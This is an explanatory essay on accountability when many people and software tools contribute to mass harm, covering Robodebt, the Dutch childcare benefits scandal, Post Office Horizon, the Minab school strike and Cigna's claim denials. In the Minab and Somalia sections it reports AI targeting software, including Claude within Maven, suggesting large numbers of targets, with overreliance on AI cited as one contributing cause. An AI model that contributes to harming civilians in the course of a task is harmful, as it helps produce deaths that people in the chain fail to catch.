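# Accountability for mass harm caused by many people working with AI tools

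## The problem and the terms used to describe it

It is hard to hold people accountable for mass harm when many people each contribute a small part of it. Governments and large companies have always had this difficulty. Software makes it more common because a tool that scores or flags people lets an organisation decide thousands of cases by one procedure, and a flaw in that procedure can hurt thousands of people. Some of these tools use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples, and these are what most people now mean by AI. Others follow rules that people wrote.

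Suppose a government department that pays housing benefit wants to recover money it has overpaid. It buys a tool from a vendor. The tool gives each claimant a risk score from 0 to 100, which estimates how likely it is that the claimant was overpaid. A manager in the department decides that everyone who scores above 70 goes on a list. A caseworker opens each file on the list and approves or rejects a demand for repayment. Approved demands go to a collection agency, which takes the money out of people's wages. If 20,000 people receive demands in a year, one in ten of them owes nothing, and sixty caseworkers share the files equally, then 2,000 people lose money that was theirs, and each caseworker has approved about 33 mistaken demands among about 300 correct ones.

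Everyone involved in taking money from those 2,000 people can accurately say that somebody else made the decision. The vendor's engineers can say that they sold a score and the department chose how to use it. The manager set a cut-off for a review list but did not demand money from anyone, since every demand needed a caseworker's approval. The caseworker can say that the vendor produced the score, the manager set the cut-off, and the instructions were to approve unless the file showed a reason not to. The agency collects debts that the department has certified and has no power to reopen them.

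A decision chain is a sequence of people, organisations and tools that ends in a harmful decision. In this chain, the vendor is the developer (the organisation that builds the system) and the department is the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use). The caseworker is an approver, a person whose sign-off the procedure requires before the tool's output takes effect.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

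Everyday speech treats these three words as near-synonyms, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none follow, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get redress for people. On this definition, publishing the risk tool's code would not make the department accountable. A forum could examine the code, but nobody would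 yet have to answer its questions.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or credit. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual conditions. The person must have been at least one cause of the outcome, had a practical chance to act otherwise, and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect. Every caseworker in the example caused some of the mistaken demands, but a caseworker whose files held no sign of the mistake is not to blame.

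Liability is a legal duty to accept punishment or to pay for harm. Porter and colleagues explain that in common-law countries, a crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, while a negligence claim requires that someone breached a legal duty of care and caused harm by doing so. The law also imposes liability without personal fault. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product no matter how careful it was (strict liability), and an employer may have to pay for wrongs its employees commit (vicarious liability).

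Liability, blame and accountability can each exist without the others. If a caseworker carelessly bills a pensioner, the department may be liable for damages even though its directors did nothing wrong. An engineer at the vendor who noticed that the score gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings, and kept quiet, may deserve blame even though no law required the engineer to speak. If nobody ever questions the engineer, there is no accountability either. A minister who took office after the demands were sent may have to explain them to parliament, and may lose the post over them, without being morally responsible for the errors or legally required to pay. A rule that made the vendor pay a fixed sum for every wrong demand would create liability without requiring anyone to explain the errors.

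### The problem of many hands

The difficulty in the example is usually called the problem of many hands, a name given to it by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. It is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. It was already common to reply by placing responsibility on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, or by spreading it over the whole group. Thompson thought both replies distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed to keep judging individuals by asking whether each was a cause of the outcome and acted voluntarily, and to examine closely the excuses officials offer on either point.

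Several of those excuses are weak, including "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson (2017) notes in *Designing Responsibility* that this is often true in organisations, since one official can usually replace another. But if it excuses the first caseworker, it also excuses every possible replacement, so nobody is responsible for a demand that somebody certainly approved. Thompson therefore adopts a looser test of causation from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had there been no other act sufficient to produce that outcome.

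Ignorance is also a weak general excuse. It fails when the official chose not to know or was negligent in not knowing. The manager who set the cut-off cannot plead ignorance if he or she knew that mistaken demands were probable, even without foreseeing any particular one. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. They still chose among those options, and Thompson holds them responsible for that choice.

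Individual responsibility therefore goes further than the four replies in the example suggest, but Thompson acknowledges that it has limits. Even after investigators have identified everyone at fault and apportioned the blame as well as they can, the harm may seem greater than all those faults combined. Thirty-three hasty approvals are a modest failing, and a badly chosen cut-off may be a worse one, but it is hard to list failings of this kind that together seem as grave as what happened to 2,000 people. Better record-keeping would help by showing who did what, but it would not reduce this gap between the faults and the harm.

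Bovens is more concerned with the practical difficulty of finding out who did what. Many people handle a decision, and staff often leave before the rules they wrote take effect, so an organisation's conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Bovens gives four options for a forum that still wants an answer. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor. It can call the person at the top to answer for everyone below, as parliaments do with ministers. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which is quick but mostly unfair, because it treats the director who gave an order like the statistician who processed the data. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last option the most adequate morally, but it needs the most evidence, and it is the one to which Thompson's shortfall applies.

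### Four barriers in computing

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the spread of computers was weakening accountability, and she named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, restated the four barriers and updated them for machine learning. The analysis starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which holds that people are to blame for harm they caused by acting faultily. Each barrier makes some part of that judgement harder.

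When many hands contribute to a system, the cause of a harm is harder to identify. Software involves many hands at several levels: companies where no one person controls development, separate teams writing separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and the hardware they run on. Machine learning adds datasets and pretrained models that outsiders built for general use. A developer can therefore inherit a flaw from a company it has had no contact with.

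Calling an error a "bug" obscures the fault, because if every large program contains errors, this one looks like bad luck. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because a statistical model has an expected rate of error. They imagine a tool that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy, whose makers can describe each missed tumour as one of the expected six per cent. The vendor in the benefits example could say the same of its one wrong demand in ten. The defence is weaker than it sounds, because somebody decided that this error rate was good enough.

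The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. Once people have blamed the computer, they tend to stop looking for the humans who built the system or relied on it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helped cause the harm but had no intent.

Ownership without liability is a different kind of barrier, because the company that profits from a tool need not answer for the harm even when the cause and the fault are clear. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability for them in the licence terms, and some cite trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues consider all four barriers avoidable, because they trace them to how companies produce software, how institutions adopt it and the industry's political influence, all of which people can change.

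### The responsibility gap

Thompson and Nissenbaum assumed that somebody was usually at fault, even if it was hard to say who. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) described a case in which that assumption fails. He begins from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

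Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use, and nobody in the building had told it to change them. Matthias concludes that no one has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap. The term now covers any situation in which harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

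Matthias's argument fits a chain with human approvers less well than one might expect. One of his other examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but sets the idea aside because the system is meant for places that have no expert. The benefits department does have caseworkers, so it has a responsibility gap only if their checking is too weak to count as control. The argument also depends on the software learning, so it does not apply to software with fixed rules, which a programmer can read and correct. Some of the best-documented scandals over automated decisions involved software of that kind.

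Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning is not the only source of responsibility gaps. Bureaucracies and companies can create them with little or no AI, through the problem of many hands, and machine learning makes them worse because the people who work with the system can't see how it works. Philosophers still dispute whether responsibility gaps exist.

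### Transitional justice

Societies emerging from war or dictatorship have had to deal with the problem of many hands on a much larger scale. Transitional justice means the measures a society takes to deal with mass abuses after such a period. Murphy (2022), in *Technology and Transitional Justice*, mentions the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War as one common starting point for its history, and dates its modern revival to the end of authoritarian rule in South America in the late 1980s. Prominent later examples are South Africa after apartheid and Colombia after its long civil conflict.

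The United Nations' *Transitional Justice* (2023), a guidance note from the Secretary-General, divides the field into four parts. Criminal justice means prosecuting perpetrators. Truth-seeking establishes what happened and who authorised it, often through a truth commission, a temporary official body that investigates a pattern of past abuses and reports publicly. Reparation is what victims receive, such as money, restitution, rehabilitation or an apology. Guarantees of non-recurrence are changes meant to stop the abuses from happening again, such as reforming institutions or vetting officials (screening them for past conduct and removing those found unfit). A government need not begin all four at once, but the United Nations does not accept one as a substitute for another.

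It is natural to compare harmful decision chains with the wrongdoing that Murphy describes as normalised, collective and political. Such wrongdoing becomes an ordinary fact of life for the people it targets, and its perpetrators act as members of groups and typically include agents of the state. Victims can number in the thousands or the millions. Participants may also number in the thousands, far more than any court system could try, so societies that faced it had to decide whom to prosecute and what to do about everyone else. They also came to accept forms of accountability other than punishment in proportion to guilt, which is hard to calculate when many people contributed to the harm. In the benefits example, an inquiry could establish how the cut-off came to be 70, and the department could repay the 2,000 claimants, before anyone had settled how much blame each caseworker deserved.

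The comparison may still fail, because Murphy uses the term "transitional society" only for places that combine such wrongdoing with pervasive inequality, a precarious political future and real doubt about the state's authority to judge. A stable democracy with a faulty benefits system may not meet all of these conditions.

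## Four cases of mass harm caused through tools and officials

Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have each had a real case of the chain in the benefits example. The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to pick families for checks, and the American military used it to help choose targets in Iran. But Australia's debt scheme used simple arithmetic, and the British Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software.

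### Robodebt

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, because the payment for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office holds a yearly total. In late 2014, officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, began planning to find overpaid people by comparing the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging. Software divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight of that year. If the average was higher than the reported figure, the department asked the person to prove that the report was right. Anyone who could not prove it received a demand for the supposed overpayment.

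Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Tax office records would show A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would infer that this person had failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The data and the division are correct, but the method assumes level earnings, which is wrong for people with casual or interrupted work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. They needed payslips to rebut the inference, sometimes from as far back as 2010.

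No caseworker had to approve each demand, so the approvals that mattered came from ministers before the scheme began. The Minister for Social Services authorised further work on the proposal, a measure for checking welfare payments, on 20 February 2015, and the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March. It was one of 51 budget proposals the minister had submitted from that portfolio. The submission did not mention averaging, which made the measure unlawful. It also did not mention that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while the two departments were preparing the submission.

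By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the averages were wrong and possibly illegal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The investigation was the best early chance to stop the scheme, but it failed because the Ombudsman depended on the departments for evidence. Officials eventually handed over the 2014 advice, along with newer advice that reached the opposite conclusion. They said the scheme had changed in between, but it had not changed in the way they described. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed.

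Other warnings followed. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that the department could not base a debt on averaging alone. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with similar debts could not learn of the rulings. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft advice that also went against averaging, and the department left it as a draft. That same year the head of Human Services raised doubts about legality with the department's chief counsel. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser below the Attorney-General, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped relying on it soon afterwards, almost five years after the first advice.

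The Federal Court approved a settlement of the victims' class action in 2021. It put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid something. A later royal commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

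The Dutch tax authority did keep a human reviewer in its process for checking childcare allowance applications. It pays the allowance to working parents in advance, based on their own estimates, and corrects the amount later. In 2013 it began using a risk classification model to decide which applications an official should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), this machine-learning model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. An official manually reviewed the applications with high scores but was not told why they had scored high.

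One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials who received files from the model could not see that nationality had contributed to the selection. They could still check the paperwork, which was often not in order because parents had to document hours, contracts and payments over a whole year. A reviewer who finds a missing signature in a file marked high-risk has some reason to think the model was right, although the same signature might be missing from thousands of files that nobody opened.

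A repayment rule unrelated to the software turned such findings into disasters. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and the tax authority read the law to mean that those who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing for the year. A parent who had received €12,000 and could document only €900 of a €1,000 contribution would therefore owe the full €12,000, rather than an amount proportional to the missing €100. If officials also recorded "intent or gross negligence", the parent could not get an ordinary instalment plan. Families lost homes and jobs over debts of this size.

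The model accounts for only part of the scandal. Some of the families the state later recognised as victims got into trouble before 2013, when no such model existed, and fraud teams also picked out whole groups by hand. In the best-known instance, officials stopped the allowances of families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven in 2014 because they suspected the agency, and the parents had to prove their own innocence. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly over the population, but each family that failed one would still have owed the full year's allowance.

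In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and the public saw it only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment of 232 families in the same case disproportionately harsh. Parents also went to court, but unlike the Australian claimants, they faced judges who agreed with the government. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

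*Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed the tax authority, ministers, the administrative courts, and parliament, which had passed a law with little room for hardship. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The higher number reflects a longer application process and wider criteria, so it does not measure the model's errors.

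### The Post Office Horizon scandal

British courts played an even larger part in the Horizon case, because the Post Office needed and obtained criminal convictions. The Post Office runs many of its branches through subpostmasters, who are self-employed and often keep a shop on the same premises. From 1999, the Post Office gave them a computer system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu built and maintained. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the difference was called a shortfall.

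Horizon sometimes calculated the wrong amount. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded the transfer of £8,000 in cash to an outlying branch. The screen froze, and pressing the key again repeated the entry, so the system logged the £8,000 four times. The accounts then showed a £24,000 shortfall, although no money was missing. Horizon used no machine learning, and engineers with access to its code and logs could trace such a bug. Subpostmasters had no such access and could see only the shortfall.

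In this case, the subpostmaster was an unwilling approver. Branches had to declare their accounts at the end of each trading period, and the system gave them no way to dispute a figure and keep trading. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses they caused through carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as their debt. Some paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance so that they could open the next morning. This looked like false accounting, and the signatures meant to confirm the computer's figures became evidence against them.

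The Post Office's investigators then took over, and its lawyers could prosecute because English law allows private prosecutions. The organisation claiming the money therefore also decided whether to treat a shortfall as a crime. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled as she followed the instructions. The investigator on her case wrote that there was no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

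Judges in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence to the contrary. That rule is sensible for a speed camera or a cash till if the defence can get the maintenance records. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults, and defendants often did not know what to ask for. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, had called for help dozens of times about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him in the civil courts for about £25,000. He lost in 2007 and went bankrupt under legal costs of more than £300,000.

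Staff at both companies knew much more than the judges did. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters. In 2010 staff from both companies discussed a bug that had affected dozens of branches, and notes of the meeting recorded a worry about its effect on current legal cases. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon data after that, but did not tell most of the people it had already convicted. In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts from a distance without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

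According to the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, about 1,000 people were convicted and about 10,000 were eligible for redress. Several of those convicted went to prison. Bereaved families told the inquiry that the affair had led to at least 13 suicides. Police are still investigating people who worked for the Post Office and Fujitsu.

### The strike on the school in Minab

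In the three civil cases, the harm went on for years, so many officials had time to act on a complaint. In Minab, a town in southern Iran, it all happened in one morning. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during lessons.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 someone fenced the building off from the base, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. Commercial satellite images showed these changes, and the school had been online for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the American military's records of possible targets, still listed the building as part of the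 base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from that record without checking it against current imagery.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Commanders never received the information. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, its replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors had criticised it in 2020. The correct information had therefore been in the American intelligence system for about seven years, but the people choosing targets did not check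 the tool that held it.

Those people were also working with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines surveillance feeds and intelligence and helps officers select and process targets. It uses machine learning, and at the time it included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Teams work in parallel and prepare many targets in advance, so this is not the time anyone spent on each target, but former officials told O'Connor that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up.

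No public document establishes that Maven chose the school. According to Just Security, if the software took in the old label without checking it, it may have passed on an existing error and made it falsely appear to be backed by analysis.

Several people had to approve the target regardless of what the software did. Under American doctrine, targeting officers must confirm that a proposed target is currently lawful, military lawyers review it at each level of command, and a commander decides whether to strike. But lawyers who work from the same outdated label will reach the same wrong answer, so repeating the review does little to catch the error. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains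 unclear whether anyone carried it out for the school.

#### Human error or overreliance on AI

Early accounts blamed people and old data. *The New York Times* reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* described this as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Investigators were considering whether an AI tool had contributed, but officials called that unlikely, according to Just Security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it.

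In September 2026, Bloomberg gave a different emphasis, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays the reported findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed. The cuts had gutted an office for protecting civilians, and officers used AI for work that had taken human analysts hours. Erfan's headline overstates the findings, which list AI as one of four causes.

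The two accounts can be reconciled. A command with too few analysts and a long list of targets will rely on whatever helps it get through the list faster. Staffing cuts then help explain the overreliance, and the outdated record explains why it was fatal in this case. Distinguishing between the accounts would require evidence of whether an officer opened a recent image of the school or accepted a target that the software had already assembled. Only the Pentagon can provide that evidence, and it has not done so.

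#### The Pentagon inquiry and the UN mission

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, members of Congress called for the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon's findings were still secret in mid-September, when a United Nations body published its own.

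That body, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, consists of three outside experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports its conclusion that the operators had aimed the missiles at the school, and that the damage was not a by-product of an attack on the base next door. The early American accounts agree on this point, since officers relying on a wrong label would also have aimed at the school.

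They disagree about how bad the mistake was. The mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not sufficiently verified it. The outdated-database explanation leaves this out. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission held that the failures went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) lists the material for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters: 73 interviews, satellite images, videos, photographs, analysis of munitions and official Iranian statements. Such material is good evidence of what hit the school but much weaker evidence of what particular officers in the American chain of command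 knew. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. The mission found that two hit the school, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first. Just Security describes three impacts in the compound. The time between missiles matters more than their number, because a pause gave someone a chance to look at what the first had hit. It is not publicly known whether anyone did, or whether the crew had programmed all the missiles beforehand.

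There is no final count of the dead. The UN mission gives at least 156 deaths, mostly of children, according to YAC News. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), published by Global Issues, which carries the UN's news service, reports more than 150 deaths, about 120 of them children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Just Security gives at least 165. The highest figure, more than 175 children and teachers, came from the Iranian government in March, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026).

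### Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether a targeting system makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, tried to answer that question in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), using an earlier and longer record from Somalia. The American military introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. At that stage Maven was mainly computer vision software that detected people and vehicles in drone footage. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

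Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) compares Airwars counts from the two years before Maven was introduced with those from the two years after. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the earlier period and 153 in the later one. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were reported killed or injured in about one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five after it.

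The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. Before Maven there were 0.39 recorded civilian deaths per strike, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 or so deaths reflect a higher rate of 0.52 per strike. Maven could have contributed to both increases, since its purpose included finding more targets and processing them faster.

Several other changes at about the same time could also each have raised the number of strikes and the number of deaths per strike, without any software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Airwars also could not tell which strikes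 used AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses it. Its analysis has no comparison with a similar conflict where Maven was absent.

Shabibi found no evidence that the introduction of AI reduced harm, as its advocates said it would. Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused deaths, and the numbers do not establish that it did, because the effect of the software cannot be separated from the effect of the change in rules. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the record does not support that claim either, for the same reason.

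During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. Their friend Barakat, who lost an arm, said the three were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. Maven was built to detect vehicles, and the judgement that the people inside were enemies came from elsewhere in the chain that led to the attack.

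### Where each chain could have been stopped

In all four cases, somebody had the information that would have prevented most of the harm, but that person could not stop the process, or the information did not reach anyone who could. The table lists the main opportunities to prevent the harm.

| Case | Machine learning? | Before the tool's output took effect on anyone | When someone approved or enforced a particular result | After the first warnings |
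|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No. The software divided yearly income by 26. | Officials could have told Cabinet about averaging and the 2014 legal advice. | An officer could have obtained fortnightly pay records before the department sent a demand. | The Ombudsman could have stopped it in 2017 with truthful evidence. The department could have followed the tribunal's rulings that year. |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, in selecting files for review. The recovery rule did not depend on it. | The tax authority could have left nationality out of the model. Parliament could have written a hardship clause. | Reviewers could have seen the reasons for a score, and reclaimed only the part of the allowance in doubt. | Managers could have acted on the 2017 memo. The Council of State could have required proportionate recovery before 2019. |
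| Post Office Horizon | No. It was accounting software. | Fujitsu and the Post Office could have given branches a way to dispute a figure. | Investigators could have examined error logs before alleging theft. Courts could have required proof that the system worked. | The Post Office could have disclosed known bugs in 2010, and told convicted people about the barrister's warning in 2013. |
| Minab | Yes, in Maven. Its part in selecting the school is not public. | The intelligence agency could have linked the analyst's 2019 note to the target database and corrected the entry. | Officers could have checked a recent satellite image or carried out the optional vetting. | Anyone watching could have halted later missiles after the first impact, if their flight still allowed it. |

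## What human approval of a machine's output does to responsibility

The subpostmaster signed accounts that Horizon had got wrong, the Dutch official reviewed a high-risk file, and the commander approved the strike in Minab. A record of such approvals makes it easy to identify who let a decision through. It is harder to say whether that person deserves the blame, because people often approve things they have no means of judging.

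### What an approver needs

The usual conditions for blame require that someone who checks a machine's output has enough time to examine the case, information that allows a check, the competence to use that information, and real power to refuse.

The person approving the output needs information besides the tool's own answer. A caseworker in the benefits department who sees only a score of 83 can only accept it or guess. A competent caseworker knows how the tool goes wrong as well as benefits law. One who has never heard that irregular earnings distort the score won't look for them. The power to refuse depends on what happens to people who use it. If the department lets caseworkers reject any demand but cuts the bonus of anyone who rejects more than a few, they have that power formally but not in practice.

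An approver who lacks any one of the four cannot check properly. The caseworkers in the benefits example each handle about 333 files a year, fewer than two per working day, so they have plenty of time. But if the department shows them only the score, they could spend all day on a file without finding the mistake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the requirement more abstractly, as two tests of human control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. "Tracing" requires that an investigator can follow that behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The same work also distinguishes three roles. People in the loop approve each decision, people on the loop monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and people over the loop set its goals and review overall results. The caseworker is in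 the loop, and the manager who chose the cut-off of 70 is over it. That manager never sees a payslip, but could ask how many demands claimants overturned on appeal.

### Seconds per case

The best-documented review times come from health insurance and involve ordinary software. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, uses a program called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis code on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the program marks the claim for denial and sends it to a staff doctor, because many states require a doctor to review denials on medical grounds. According to internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening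 the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one doctor's time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, about 3,000 per working day. At the same speed, signing them would have taken about an hour a day. If each had taken four minutes, one day's denials would have taken 200 hours.

Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence, that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks automatically. The low cost does limit the harm, but the 94 per cent figure is irrelevant to the complaint, which concerns the claims Cigna refused. Cigna also pointed out that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code and patients can appeal. But an internal document estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, which would leave about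 285,000 of those 300,000 denials unappealed. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Policyholders sued, and a federal judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna's rules call for a medical director to evaluate whether care was necessary, as Courthouse News reported. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed in the federal court for eastern California.

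Slower review can fail too. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the work of Debby Day, who decided on requests for expensive treatment after nurses had prepared a recommendation. Her position was much like that of someone who approves a machine's output, though the recommendations came from nurses. Cigna's dashboard listed four minutes for a request of this kind. Day took longer and found serious mistakes. One nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's, and another had recommended refusing a neck scan when the injury was to the hip.

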